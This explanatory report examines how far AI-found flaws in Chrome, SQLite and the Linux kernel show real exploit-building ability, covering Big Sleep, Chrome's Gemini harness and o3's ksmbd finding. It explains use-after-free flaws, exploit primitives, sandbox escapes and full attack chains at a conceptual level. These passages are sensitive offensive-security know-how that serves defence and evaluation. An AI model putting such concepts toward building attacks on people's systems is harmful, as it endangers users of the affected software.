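# What AI-discovered browser and kernel vulnerabilities show about exploit capability

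## From a software flaw to a full attack on a browser or kernel

A vulnerability, or flaw, is an error in software that an attacker could use to break a security rule. An exploit is a program that uses the flaw to give the attacker something they should not have, such as the ability to run code on someone else's machine. Turning a flaw into an exploit takes skill, and until recently only people did it. Since 2024, AI systems have found real flaws in web browsers and operating-system kernels, and by autumn 2026 companies were reporting AI-built exploits for both. A kernel is the core program that manages memory and hardware and controls what every other program may do. Some of the early finds had no published exploit. How much those finds show about the ability to attack depends on how much work it takes to turn a flaw into a working attack, and browsers and kernels require an unusually large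 amount.

### From an error to control of the machine

An attacker can use a flaw only if it is reachable, meaning that the attacker can make the program run the faulty code with the access they already have. In a browser, that usually means through a web page. The usual evidence of reachability is a proof of concept, an input or small program that triggers the flaw, often with no result beyond a crash. A crash is weak evidence of a vulnerability. Chromium is the open-source browser on which Google builds Chrome, and its *Severity Guidelines for Security Issues* warns that most crashes do not indicate a vulnerability, because the browser is designed to crash in a controlled way when, for instance, memory runs out. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) points out that even when the flaw is real, a proof of concept shows that someone can reproduce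 or reach it, but not whether an attacker could do any harm with it.

The attacker's next step is to turn the flaw into something they can control. In a use-after-free, a very common class of flaw, a program releases a piece of memory and then keeps using it. If the attacker's data lands in that memory before the program uses it again, the program will act on that data. At first this may give the attacker only a small and unreliable influence, which they try to develop into an exploit primitive, a controlled ability such as reading or writing memory of their choice. *The V8 Sandbox* (2024), written by the developers of V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, explains that exploit writers usually want this ability first because it lets them change the values that determine which instructions the program runs next.

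Defences called mitigations make a flaw harder to exploit without removing it. Address randomisation, for example, puts a program's code and data at unpredictable places in memory, so an attacker who can write anywhere still does not know where to write. To get past it, the attacker often needs leaked information, sometimes from a second flaw. Chromium's developers give such leaks a Medium rating because a leak that does no damage alone may still supply what another exploit needs.

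An attacker who gets through achieves code execution, meaning the program runs the attacker's instructions with the program's own permissions. Browsers deliberately limit those permissions, so the attacker also needs a sandbox escape to reach the rest of the machine. On an operating system, the corresponding goal is root, the account with full control. A full chain joins exploits so that one action, such as loading a page, takes the attacker across every boundary to the goal. Researchers have begun to measure this progress in finer steps. ExploitBench, a test built on old V8 flaws, divides it into 16 capabilities in five tiers. Cheng and colleagues note that a real attacker may get only one attempt, which makes an exploit that works only occasionally much less valuable than a reliable one.

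An attacker does not always need a chain of flaws. One of the Critical flaws that Chromium's developers list as examples let web content read local files, and an attacker could use a flaw like that on its own. The developers also rate some single memory errors in Chrome's most privileged process as Critical. These ratings are judgements about what a flaw could allow. The developers consider evidence of a working exploit separately, and they fix flaws with such evidence first, whatever their severity.

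### What makes these targets hard

Part of the answer is that developers and outside researchers have spent years reviewing browser and kernel code and running fuzzers, which are programs that generate enormous numbers of odd inputs and watch for failures. This has been effective against simpler mistakes. In their post, V8's developers give a made-up example in which a function relies on a list's old length after the list has shrunk. They say this pattern is mostly extinct, thanks to better fuzzers and to the attention of developers and researchers.

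Browsers still have many flaws. A single Chrome update in July 2026 contained 370 security fixes, according to Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), and another in September contained 230. Browsers are considered hardened largely because of the barriers that surround these flaws.

V8 needs special treatment because so many attacks begin there. Every Chrome exploit that defenders caught in real use from 2021 to 2023 started with memory corruption in a renderer, the process that runs a web page's content, and 60% of those starting flaws were in V8. Rewriting the engine in a safer programming language would have limited benefit because V8 compiles JavaScript into machine code while the page runs. If the compiler's analysis of what a page can do is wrong, it will produce unsafe machine code whatever language the compiler is written in.

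The developers therefore assumed that such flaws would occur and built a sandbox to contain them. JavaScript objects are stored in a reserved region of memory. They used to hold ordinary memory addresses, which an attacker could alter to point anywhere. Those addresses have been replaced with either offsets that cannot lead outside the region or entry numbers in a protected table. Under the assumptions in V8's current technical notes, an attacker can change any memory inside the region at any time. To affect the rest of the process, the attacker needs another flaw, called a V8 sandbox bypass. The sandbox slows typical workloads by about 1%. In 2024 the developers compared the version in Chrome 123 to a beta release, with a number of problems still to solve.

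Chrome adds a second barrier outside that cage by running each renderer in a process sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions that keep a compromised renderer away from the rest of the machine. Chromium's design document for Windows gives the renderer almost no rights of its own. A privileged browser process, the broker, checks the renderer's requests against a policy and performs only those that the policy allows. The developers reason that nobody can predict how so large a program will behave on every possible input, so it is better to limit in advance what the code can do, however badly it goes wrong. An attacker can escape the sandbox through a flaw in the broker or another privileged process. Chrome's developers have made that harder with MiraclePtr, which is designed to block the exploitation of use-after-free flaws. On desktop systems, it covers the processes outside the renderer.

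"Sandbox" in a security notice can therefore mean either the V8 sandbox or Chrome's process sandbox, though it usually means the latter. A typical attack that begins in V8 has to escape both. *The V8 Heap Sandbox* (2024), a set of slides from the OffensiveCon conference, shows the resulting chain as three flaws, one in V8 and one in each sandbox.

Chrome flaws fit into different places in such a chain. According to Help Net Security's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026), Google fixed a V8 flaw in September 2026 that attackers were already using, and the official description lists only code execution "inside the sandbox" as its effect. (A zero-day is a flaw not yet known to those who must fix it, and a CVE number identifies a flaw in the public catalogue.) An attacker could use this flaw to begin an attack. Five months earlier, Google had fixed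 a flaw in Dawn, Chrome's graphics component, that was useful only for continuing an attack after the renderer had been compromised, according to Help Net Security's *Google fixes Chrome zero-day with in-the-wild exploit (CVE-2026-5281)* (2026).

### Why one flaw can be enough in a kernel

The V8 cage follows an older design, the separation of user programs from the kernel. Each program runs in its own memory, so a faulty program can crash without damaging the others, and it must go through the kernel to reach anything outside that memory. The process sandbox depends on this separation because the kernel enforces the sandbox's restrictions. Chromium's developers acknowledge that a bug in the operating system can defeat the sandbox. To reduce the exposure, they block the renderer from using one large family of Windows system calls, but they cannot block all system calls.

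On an ordinary Linux machine, no further sandbox confines the kernel. The kernel keeps the records of what each user may do, so an attacker who can rewrite its memory can change those records. One flaw can therefore give root access. The attacker still has to get past address randomisation and other mitigations, and may need the same flaw both to leak information from kernel memory and to write to it.

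For defenders, the access an attacker needs beforehand makes up for this. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) explains that kernel flaws an attacker can trigger over a network without logging in are rare, and that most require the attacker to be running code on the machine already. Exploiting a flaw that requires this access is called local privilege escalation, in which the attacker goes from an ordinary user account, a compromised web application or a sandboxed process to full control.

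A sandboxed process may be a browser's renderer, so a kernel flaw can also be part of a browser attack. Chromium's developers count a kernel flaw as a possible sandbox escape and rate it High, one level below a complete chain. Espionage groups have been using a kit named BlueMoon that combines recent Chrome and Windows zero-days, according to Arghire (2026) in *BlueMoon Exploit Kit Chains Recent Chrome, Windows Zero-Days*. Counting flaws is a poor way to compare a browser attack with a kernel attack, because an attack that uses three flaws to get in from a web page solves a different problem from one that uses a single flaw from a user account.

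### A 27-year-old flaw in Chrome

On 9 November 2026 Google fixed CVE-2026-125350, a use-after-free in libxslt, a library that turns certain XML documents into web pages. The flaw illustrates how far a serious browser flaw can get on its own. Infobae's *Google corrigió una falla de Chrome que ya usaban atacantes* (2026) reports that Google's record credits Arni Hardarson, co-founder of the Melbourne firm Neonix Security, who reported it on 12 October, and an anonymous person who reported it on 6 November. (An early account, International Business Times Australia's *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026), credits Hardarson with a different flaw in the same component.) Hardarson told the Australian technology publication Information Age that AI "helped a lot", but that he guided the research himself through code analysis and targeted tests. People did most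 of the work of finding the flaw, so "human-led" is a fair description, but "human-found" without qualification would leave out AI's contribution.

The library dates from 1999, and Hardarson says the flawed code is just as old. If so, it survived 27 years of use in prominent software, which suggests that the inspection described above is uneven. Google had already announced plans in October 2025 to drop libxslt, citing old, complex code prone to memory errors. It withdrew support on 17 November 2026, eight days after the fix.

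In Hardarson's tests, a specially made page could trigger the flaw without the user installing anything or approving a prompt. An attacker who succeeded could run code inside the process sandbox and read or change data available to that browser process, including the contents of the page in the tab. To install malware or take over the computer, the attacker would generally have needed another flaw. Google rated this flaw High, the usual level in Chromium's guidelines for code execution that stays within the sandbox.

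A publicly shared test does even less, only crashing an unpatched Chrome. Google confirmed that real attackers had a working exploit, but did not name them or describe their method. Gerke notes in *Google Chrome mit aktiv ausgenutzter Sicherheitslücke* that it is unknown whether they combined the flaw with others. They may have had a full chain, or they may have settled for what a single tab contained. Hardarson did not know about the attacks when he reported the flaw. Nobody could have inferred from his report or the public test that a working exploit existed.

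### Top-tier capability, and what to ask of each case

From here on, "top-tier exploit capability" means the ability to build full chains against current, default-configured, fully defended targets. A current target is the latest release, with all published fixes. A default-configured target has the settings an ordinary user has, since an unusual option can expose code that few people run. A fully defended target has its sandboxes and mitigations switched on. A local root exploit on such a system is a serious achievement and may be the most valuable link in an attack, but it makes a full chain only when combined with something that gets the attacker onto the machine.

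Google's rewards for outside researchers give a rough idea of how special this ability is. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that in 2026 the company cut its base payment for a memory-safety flaw in Chrome to $500 and dropped some bonuses after a flood of AI-generated submissions. A full exploit chain on the latest systems and hardware can still earn up to $250,000, according to Help Net Security's *Google to pay up to $1.5 million*. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because better findings earn more than the $500 base, while $250,000 is a maximum. Still, the September V8 flaw, which attackers were using, earned its finder $2,500.

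Announcements about AI and exploits are often vague about the details that separate a $500 finding from a $250,000 one. Five questions help to identify those details in each case.

1. What did the system start with? A model that receives a description of a known flaw, and an input that triggers it, has been spared the search.
2. What did it produce? The answer may be a crash, a primitive, code execution inside a sandbox or a full chain, and a count of successes means little without the number of attempts.
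3. Which defences were on? Researchers can switch off address randomisation or the V8 sandbox for a test, and Cheng and colleagues report results from one benchmark, ExploitGym, whose standard setting does so.
4. What did people do? In XBOW's Chrome attack of August 2026, AI agents developed the exploit stages while researchers chose the targets and decided which parts to join, as Dolan-Gavitt (2026), in *Zero to Calc in Six Days*, recounts.
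5. Who checked the result? A company's word about its own model is weaker evidence than confirmation from the people who had to fix the flaw. For the libxslt flaw, Google supplied both the fix and the statement that an exploit existed, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities a day later.

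## Google's Big Sleep in SQLite and Chrome, 2024 to 2026

Big Sleep is an AI agent, a language model that works through a task in steps using software tools. Google uses it to look for unknown vulnerabilities. Project Zero, Google's team that hunts for zero-days, built it with the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. Since 2024, Big Sleep has found flaws in the SQLite database engine, in Chrome and in Apple's browser engine. Google's accounts of these finds include no exploits, partly because of how the system works.

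### A search that ends with a crash

Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, a harness (the software around a model that gives it tools, tasks and checks) that Project Zero began developing in mid-2023. Glazunov and Brand (2024) describe four tools, modelled on how a human researcher works. A code browser lets the model read any function and find every reference to it. The model can use Python to calculate values and build precise inputs, and a debugger to run the target program, pause it and inspect its state. The fourth tool lets it report success or give up.

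A model can describe a convincing flaw that does not exist, so when the model reports success, a separate controller in Naptime checks whether an agreed condition holds, typically a crash. The researchers compile the target with AddressSanitizer, which makes memory errors easier to detect and reproduce. They start many independent runs and use the automatic check to identify the successful ones. They had hoped that a model would weigh several ideas in a single run, but this was very inefficient in practice.

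Google's researchers tested the Naptime design on CyberSecEval 2, Meta's set of small artificial programs with planted flaws. Meta had shown models the source code and asked for an immediate answer, with no tools and no room to reason, and the models did badly. One group of tests required a very simple form of exploitation, in which the model had to use a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, to make the program print a score it could not normally print. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 on these tests in Meta's paper. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 in one run and a perfect 1.00 when given 20 runs. Extra attempts alone do not explain the gain, since 20 attempts without the tools reached only 0.20.

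The other group of tests required only a crash. GPT-4 Turbo's score on these tests rose from 0.16 to 0.76 with 20 runs, but Glazunov and Brand noticed that some of the programs had an easy, unintended crash. When they removed it, the score fell to 0.55. They also acknowledged that the tests bear little resemblance to real security research. Every test program contained a flaw that the model could reach from the command line, whereas much of real research is finding the right place to look and understanding what an attacker can control.

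Big Sleep avoids some of that difficulty by starting from a code change that developers have already made. Project Zero had seen attackers repeatedly exploit variants of flaws that had already been fixed, and it reasoned that searching for such variants would suit a language model better than an open-ended search. The agent starts with the concrete theory that code near a previous bug probably contains a similar one.

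### The 2024 flaw in SQLite

The first real target was SQLite, a widely used open-source database engine. It is neither a browser nor a kernel, but its developers and outside projects test it heavily. Earlier in 2024, a team in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, had found a flaw in SQLite, and Google Project Zero wanted to see whether its agent could find a more serious one.

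The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite and removed the trivial ones by hand. For each remaining change, they gave the agent the developers' description and the altered lines, and asked it to look for related problems in the current code. In the successful run, the agent used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model and started with a large change and a vague hypothesis that SQLite was mishandling certain conditions in a query. It adapted a test that had come with the change, but the test failed because it needed a component missing from the agent's copy of SQLite. The agent then searched for a built-in replacement and wrote a new test, which crashed the program by triggering a slightly different flaw from the one it was looking for. Project Zero says this often happens to people too. After the crash, the agent's explanation became much more exact, and its report was almost ready to send.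 The SQLite developers received the report in early October and fixed the flaw the same day, before it had appeared in an official release.

The flaw is a stack buffer underflow, meaning that the program writes to memory before the start of a buffer on the stack, where running functions keep their working data. The agent's crash showed only that an assertion had failed in its copy of SQLite. Assertions are checks that stop the program when one of its developers' assumptions is false, and release versions leave them out. When the researchers tested how a release version would behave, the program kept running, wrote outside the buffer and damaged a stored memory address that it was about to use.

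Project Zero calls the flaw exploitable because of that damaged address. An attacker who could choose its new value might be able to control what the program reads or writes next. But the researchers did not demonstrate that anyone could choose it, and they noted that the effect varies with the compiler and its settings. They call the flaw exploitable in the post's introduction but describe a "likely exploitable condition" in the technical explanation. The more cautious wording fits the evidence better, because they built no exploit and their public evidence does not establish a primitive.

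Google believed this was the first public case of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used real-world software. ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* notes that Google acknowledged other AI tools had already found other types of flaw, so the claim is narrower than some headlines suggested.

Years of testing had missed the flaw mostly because the fuzzers had not covered the affected code. The setup used by OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing service for open-source software, left out the SQLite extension that contained the flaw, and another setup used an older version of the code without the mistake. A third could have reached it, but few people seem to have used that one. The flaw had therefore not survived years of direct fuzzing. Project Zero later ran a fuzzer on the right program for 150 hours of processor time and found nothing.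 The researchers acknowledge that this fuzzer copes poorly with database queries, because most of the random text it generates is not a valid query. They thought a fuzzer written specially for the target would probably be at least as good as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

### A flaw that attackers were said to be preparing to use

In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965. In *A summer of security*, Walker (2025), Google's president of global affairs, described the flaw as critical, known only to "threat actors" (attackers) and about to be used. He believed this was the first time anyone had used an AI agent to directly foil an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in the wild.

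Big Sleep's search began with clues from Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks attackers. A Google spokesperson says in The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* that the group had found traces suggesting that someone was preparing a zero-day, but could not tell which flaw it was. The group passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the flaw. Joyce (2025), in *Cloud CISO Perspectives*, adds that without Big Sleep a person would have had to go through two versions of the source code by hand to find the vulnerability. Joyce runs the threat intelligence group and so gives a first-hand account, but does not say how far the clues had narrowed the search.

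Google declined to tell The Record who the attackers were or what the clues had been, and SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that it refused to share further technical details. Outsiders can confirm that the flaw existed, that it corrupted memory and that SQLite's developers fixed it in version 3.50.2 in late June, but not whether attackers had it or were about to use it. SecurityWeek found no reports of attackers ever exploiting a SQLite flaw, and CISA's list of exploited vulnerabilities, which is known to be incomplete, included none. This is only weak evidence against Google's claim, because an attack that defenders stopped in time would leave no such report.

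If the whole claim is true, Big Sleep could find a specific flaw from limited clues quickly enough to help defenders. That would provide almost no evidence about whether Big Sleep could exploit the flaw, because any exploit came from the attackers. People presumably wrote it, since Joyce says in the same post that Google had not yet seen anything like an attack by an AI agent.

### Twenty flaws, and then Chrome

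In August 2025 Google published its first list of flaws found by Big Sleep, all 20 of them in open-source software. According to iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI*, they were in a graphics engine, an image converter, a multimedia framework, printer filters, a small JavaScript engine, a program for transforming XML documents and the Redis database. Google gave all 20 a fix priority of P2 and rated their possible impact from low to high. Big Sleep found and reproduced each flaw without human help, but a human expert reviews the findings before Google reports them, according to TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues*. Google withheld the technical explanations and proofs of concept under its 90-day disclosure policy to give developers time to fix the flaws.

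A flaw can pass that review and still be of little use to an attacker, or at least the software's maintainers may think so. It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* recounts a dispute over a bug that Big Sleep found in FFmpeg, a multimedia project maintained by volunteers. The bug was in code for playing the video in a 1995 computer game. The maintainers objected to the finding and to a rich company sending volunteers security reports without fixes. A count of confirmed flaws gives a flaw like this one the same weight as a flaw in a browser's core code.

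Big Sleep found flaws in core browser components. It found five in WebKit, the engine behind Safari, that could corrupt memory or crash the browser, and Apple patched them (Expert Insights, *Google AI Agent Identifies Vulnerabilities In Apple's Safari WebKit*, 2025). Between August and October 2025, Google fixed at least nine flaws in Chrome that it credited to Big Sleep. Six were in V8 and three were in ANGLE, a graphics library. Google rated one Critical, six High, one Medium and one Low.

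The Critical one was a use-after-free in ANGLE, CVE-2025-9478. Big Sleep found it and human researchers then verified it, according to Hackread's *Google Big Sleep AI Tool Finds Critical Chrome Vulnerability*. The other ANGLE flaws, both High, were an out-of-bounds write, listed in release notes that FreeBSD republished, and a buffer overflow that SC Media covered. ANGLE's position in the browser made these flaws more serious. In October 2025, *Q3 2025 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2025) described continuing work to allow Chrome's developers to move ANGLE inside the renderer's sandbox and so "reduce the value of exploiting ANGLE". An attacker who exploited a flaw in ANGLE at the time could therefore have ended up outside the sandbox that confines an attacker who exploits V8.

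Four of the V8 flaws were rated High. Paganini's (2025) *Google fixed Chrome flaw found by Big Sleep AI* describes an out-of-bounds write, and BeyondMachines' *Google releases security update for Chrome patching high severity V8 engine flaws* describes an integer overflow, in which the result of a calculation does not fit the space reserved for it. FreeBSD lists the other two, a timing error and an "inappropriate implementation", from Chrome's October notes. Google (2025) rated one more V8 flaw Medium and another Low in its notes for Chrome 141. The Low one was a use-after-free, the same class as the Critical flaw in ANGLE, so a flaw's class is a poor guide to what an attacker could do with it.

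The public descriptions give little beyond each flaw's class and severity. The catalogue entry for the Critical flaw, reproduced in Enginsight's *CVE-2025-9478*, says an attacker could "potentially exploit heap corruption" with a specially made web page. The people who know the code best made that judgement and had good reason to act on it, but nobody outside Google has seen it tested.

### Gemini across the whole of Chrome

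Big Sleep had concentrated on V8 and the graphics code. In early 2026 Chrome's security team built another harness, using Gemini, to search the rest of the browser. One of its first notable finds was a flaw that had been in the code for more than 13 years, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). An attacker who had already taken over a renderer could use it to make the privileged browser process read local files. SecurityWeek identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-3545.

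With this find, Google's AI systems had discovered flaws for two different stages of a browser attack. The V8 flaws could have let an attacker begin inside the renderer, and the old flaw could have let them escape the process sandbox. A full chain would also have needed a V8 sandbox bypass, and all the flaws would have had to be present in the same version of Chrome. Google has published nothing to suggest that anyone tried to build one. The sandbox escape may have taken less work to exploit than a memory flaw, because tricking a privileged process into doing the wrong thing sounds more like abusing a faulty rule than corrupting memory. If so, an attacker would not have had to develop a primitive first.

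The team then extended the harness with models from other developers, along with a knowledge base of Chrome's past vulnerabilities and the complete history of its code. A second "critic" agent assesses the findings using files in which developers explain which parts of the browser should trust which others. The harness also goes over the same code several times, because a model may find on one pass what it missed on another.

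Naptime's agent ran the target and watched how it behaved, whereas Chrome's AI analyses source code "strictly at rest", on locked-down machines without general internet access. This difference matters for exploitation because developing an exploit usually means running the program repeatedly and adjusting each attempt, which a system that only reads code cannot do. An automated process later tries to reproduce each bug by checking the report for a proof of concept and testing it on the affected versions of Chrome. Other agents then write and criticise candidate fixes. Developers review the fixes and can change the severity rating.

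Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. The first desktop release of Chrome 141, in September 2025, contained 21 security fixes, while the first desktop release of Chrome 152, announced in August 2026, contained 327 (Google, 2026). Google also runs Big Sleep and a related tool, CodeMender, on new changes to Chrome every 24 hours, and says the two tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users in May 2026.

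AI clearly caused much of the increase. Bawa (2026), in *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security*, says the team was seeing more security bugs because models had become good at finding them. But the totals also include flaws that outsiders reported, and by March 2026 Google had received more reports than in all of 2025. The totals also include flaws found by fuzzers, which Google still finds especially effective for bugs that depend on interactions between distant parts of the code. The credits don't always show how a flaw was found. For example, the Chrome 152 notes credit one Critical use-after-free only to "Google", so a reader cannot tell whether a person, a fuzzer or a model found it. Google has not said how many of the 1,072 flaws its AI found.

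### Why the missing exploits are weak evidence

Good evidence supports Big Sleep's findings. SQLite's developers and Apple, both independent of Google, fixed flaws that Big Sleep had reported. Google both found and assessed the Chrome flaws, but it changed the browser's code in response. These cases show that from 2024 AI systems could find new, real and reachable memory flaws in software that people had tested for years.

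No exploit appeared for the flaws Big Sleep found, but this is little evidence that it could not exploit them, because one was unlikely to appear either way. Chrome's developers did not need a working exploit to rate or fix the V8 flaws Big Sleep found. Outside researchers have a financial reason to develop exploits, up to the reward Google offers for a full chain, but the entries for Big Sleep in Chrome's release notes list no payment. With hundreds of flaws waiting to be fixed, developing an exploit would also have taken time from repairs.

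Publishing an exploit would have put Chrome users at greater risk. Chrome's source code is public, so attackers can study a fix as soon as it appears there, and Google says a fix typically takes weeks to reach most users. Google therefore restricts access to bug details until a majority of users have updated. Its release notes would have been much the same whether or not it had a capable exploit-writing system.

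Project Zero did not report a working exploit for the 2024 SQLite flaw, which is some evidence that Big Sleep had not produced one, although the researchers may never have asked it to. The flaw had never been in an official release, so an exploit would have put hardly anyone at risk, and Project Zero was willing to publish the input that caused the crash. The team had also said that it wanted to keep the gap between public and private progress as small as possible, so there is a fair chance that it would have disclosed a working exploit. Little of this reasoning applies to the Chrome flaws of 2025 and 2026, because people were using the affected browser.

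## OpenAI's o3 and a use-after-free in the Linux SMB server, 2025

Google has said little about how often Big Sleep is wrong. The security researcher Sean Heelan ran a much smaller experiment on the Linux kernel and published his prompts, along with counts of hits, misses and false alarms. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), he described how o3, a reasoning model OpenAI had released about a month earlier, reported a kernel flaw that he did not know about.

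Heelan had been checking ksmbd for flaws by hand. ksmbd is a server in the Linux kernel that shares files over SMB, the network protocol Windows uses for file sharing. He started the project as a break from building tools with language models, but when o3 came out he decided to try it on the flaws he had already found. His post gives the results for one of them, CVE-2025-37778.

### A known flaw as a test

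CVE-2025-37778 is a use-after-free in the code that logs users in through Kerberos. Heelan liked it as a test because an attacker could reach the code over the network, and because finding the flaw took some thought, since a reader has to follow an object through several functions and notice that code elsewhere may use it after it is freed. But the flaw isn't extremely complicated. Heelan thought he could explain it to a colleague in ten minutes, and he estimated the relevant code at about 3,300 lines.

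Heelan gave o3 those 3,300 lines to imitate an automated tool that goes through the server one command at a time. They included the code for the command that sets up a session, the functions it calls down to three levels, and the code that receives requests and closes connections. A program could follow that rule, but Heelan chose three levels because that was deep enough to include everything relevant to this flaw, and a tool looking for unknown flaws could not set the depth that way.

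The prompt also told o3 to look for use-after-free flaws, explained how ksmbd works and what attacks it faces, and urged the model to report no bugs rather than false ones. Heelan had not tested whether this wording made any difference, and he compared writing it to "saying a prayer". In each of 100 separate runs, o3 worked only from the text it was given, with no tools to look up more code or run the server.

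o3 found the flaw in 8 of the 100 runs. In 66 runs it concluded that there was no flaw, and Heelan counts the remaining 28 reports as false alarms. (The figures add up to 102, and he does not explain the extra two.) Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 runs out of 100, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

Heelan describes this as a two- to threefold improvement over Sonnet 3.7, but the numbers are so small that two equally good models would differ by at least this much about one time in five. One reader in *I used o3 to find a remote zeroday*, a Hacker News discussion of the post, also suspected that Heelan had given Sonnet 3.7 no separate space to think before writing its report. The test is stronger evidence that o3 could find such a flaw than that it was the best model for finding it.

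### A flaw between two connections

Heelan then made the task harder by giving o3 the code for all of the server's commands, about 12,000 lines. In another 100 runs, o3 found the Kerberos flaw only once. While reading the output of the other runs, Heelan came across a report of a similar flaw that was new to him. That flaw is now listed as CVE-2025-37899.

Newer versions of SMB let a client use several connections for the same session. The session has an object that describes the logged-in user. When one connection logs off, the server frees this object, although a request on another connection may still be using it. That request can then use memory that the kernel has already freed. NVD's *CVE-2025-37899 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives the example of a second connection that is joining the session during the logoff.

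The mistake is hard to see because the logoff code looks reasonable read from top to bottom. It waits for unfinished requests before releasing the object, but only for those on its own connection. To notice the problem, a reader has to imagine two threads, which are sequences of instructions that the kernel can run at the same time, and find an order of events in which one releases an object the other still needs. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026), a study of how well AI agents reproduce known kernel flaws, contrasts this with an out-of-bounds access, which mainly requires tracking an object's size and the values used with it. The researchers hypothesise that the extra reasoning about an object's lifetime makes use-after-free flaws harder for language models. Heelan believed that his was the first public case of a language model finding a flaw of this kind.

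o3's report also revealed a mistake of his own. To fix the Kerberos flaw, he had proposed that the server clear its reference to the object right after releasing it. The new report made him realise that another thread could still use the object in the short time between those two steps. He had relied on the same feature of SMB sessions to reach an earlier ksmbd flaw, but had not thought of it here. The remaining problem received a separate number, recorded in OSV's *CVE-2025-37924* (2025). When Heelan went back to o3's reports from the first test, he found that some repeated his mistake and others had avoided it.

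As a reader who commented on Heelan's post objected, the second flaw was closely related to the one he had been testing for. Both involve the release of the same object, and Heelan had told o3 which class of flaw to look for. Problems with simultaneous logoffs in ksmbd were also already known. Zero Day Initiative's *Linux Kernel ksmbd Session Race Condition Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2023) describes an earlier flaw in which the server handled logoff and close commands without proper locking. o3 may have learned about that flaw in training, though there is no evidence that it did.

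Still, Heelan had been auditing this code himself and had missed the flaw. The flaw was also real, and the patch record shows that he wrote the fix and ksmbd's maintainer approved it. In *PATCH 6.6 ksmbd*, Kalashnikov was still adapting that fix for an older kernel version in November 2025, six months after the flaw became public.

### The cost of false alarms

With the smaller input, o3 produced 36 reports of a flaw, 8 of them correct, so a person would have to read an average of 4.5 reports for each correct one. With the larger input, Heelan estimates a signal-to-noise ratio of about 1 to 50, or about 50 reports for each correct one. He does not give the counts behind this estimate.

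Heelan thought he would need ten minutes to explain the Kerberos flaw to a colleague. If checking each report took that long, finding a correct one would take 45 minutes in the first case and more than eight hours in the second. Ten minutes may be too little for a plausible false alarm, because ruling out a clash between two threads may require reading a lot of code that the report does not mention. Heelan also knew ksmbd well, and a Hacker News reader pointed out that this put him in a good position to tell real flaws from noise. Someone without that knowledge would probably be slower and could easily throw away the one correct report. Even Heelan doubted that he would have read every report carefully enough to spot the better fix.

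More runs reduce the risk of missing a flaw but produce more reports to check. At a hit rate of 8%, about 28 runs give a 90% chance of at least one hit and produce about ten reports. At 1%, o3's rate for the Kerberos flaw in the larger input, the same chance takes about 230 runs. Machine time is cheap, so the limit is how many reports an expert can check.

Semgrep's *Mythos*, a post from a company that sells code-scanning tools, criticizes vendors who show that their product can find a famous old flaw but don't report how often it raises false alarms. Heelan's first test was also a rediscovery, but he published the false alarms, so readers can weigh the eight hits against them. However, he reported figures for only one of the flaws he had found by hand, so readers can't tell how typical the result is.

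An automatic check could remove much of the reading. Big Sleep's predecessor, Naptime, already had one in 2024. On Hacker News, another reader suggested a similar check for ksmbd, in which an agent would send inputs to the unmodified server until the kernel's memory-error detector reported an error. Heelan wrote in reply to a comment on his post that if a tool can verify the answers, it does not matter if 99% of them are nonsense. He thought it most useful to treat a language model like a fuzzer and sample from it many times.

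Such a check would work less well for CVE-2025-37899 than for most memory flaws. The error appears only when two threads run with the right timing, so a correct report could fail the test many times in a row. A strict filter would remove the false alarms but might also remove this finding.

### What Heelan did not show

In its report, o3 described the flaw as leading to "arbitrary code execution in kernel context". Heelan published no test of that claim. His post contains neither an exploit nor a crash, so in this respect he showed less than Google did for SQLite. o3 produced a written explanation of the flaw, which turned out to be correct.

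To exploit the flaw, an attacker would first have to win a race, by getting the second connection to use the object in the short time after its release. They would then have to turn the use-after-free into a working exploit despite the kernel's mitigations. According to o3's report, the kernel would only crash if the timing were slightly different. The flaw may still be exploitable. CVELogic's *CVE-2025-37899* (2025) labels it "Exploit Available" because the site has indexed two public references, but an indexed reference may not be a working exploit. The same page puts the likelihood of exploitation at 0.05%.

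The official severity scores reflect uncertainty about how dangerous the bug is. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-37899* lists three scores, each on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Who scored it | Score | Where the attacker starts | Difficulty | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red Hat | 4.7 | On the machine | High | Denial of service, such as a crash |
| NVD | 7.8 | On the machine | Low | Serious loss of secrecy, integrity and availability |
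| CVE.org | 8.8 | Over the network | Low | Serious loss of secrecy, integrity and availability |

Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, calls its figures preliminary. A working exploit would have settled at least part of this disagreement.

All three scores are based on the attacker already having some basic privileges. Heelan calls the flaw remote because the vulnerable code handles requests from the network, but if attackers do need those privileges, someone who can only connect to the server could not exploit it. The 2023 logoff flaw was worse in this respect because, according to the Zero Day Initiative, an attacker could exploit it without logging in.

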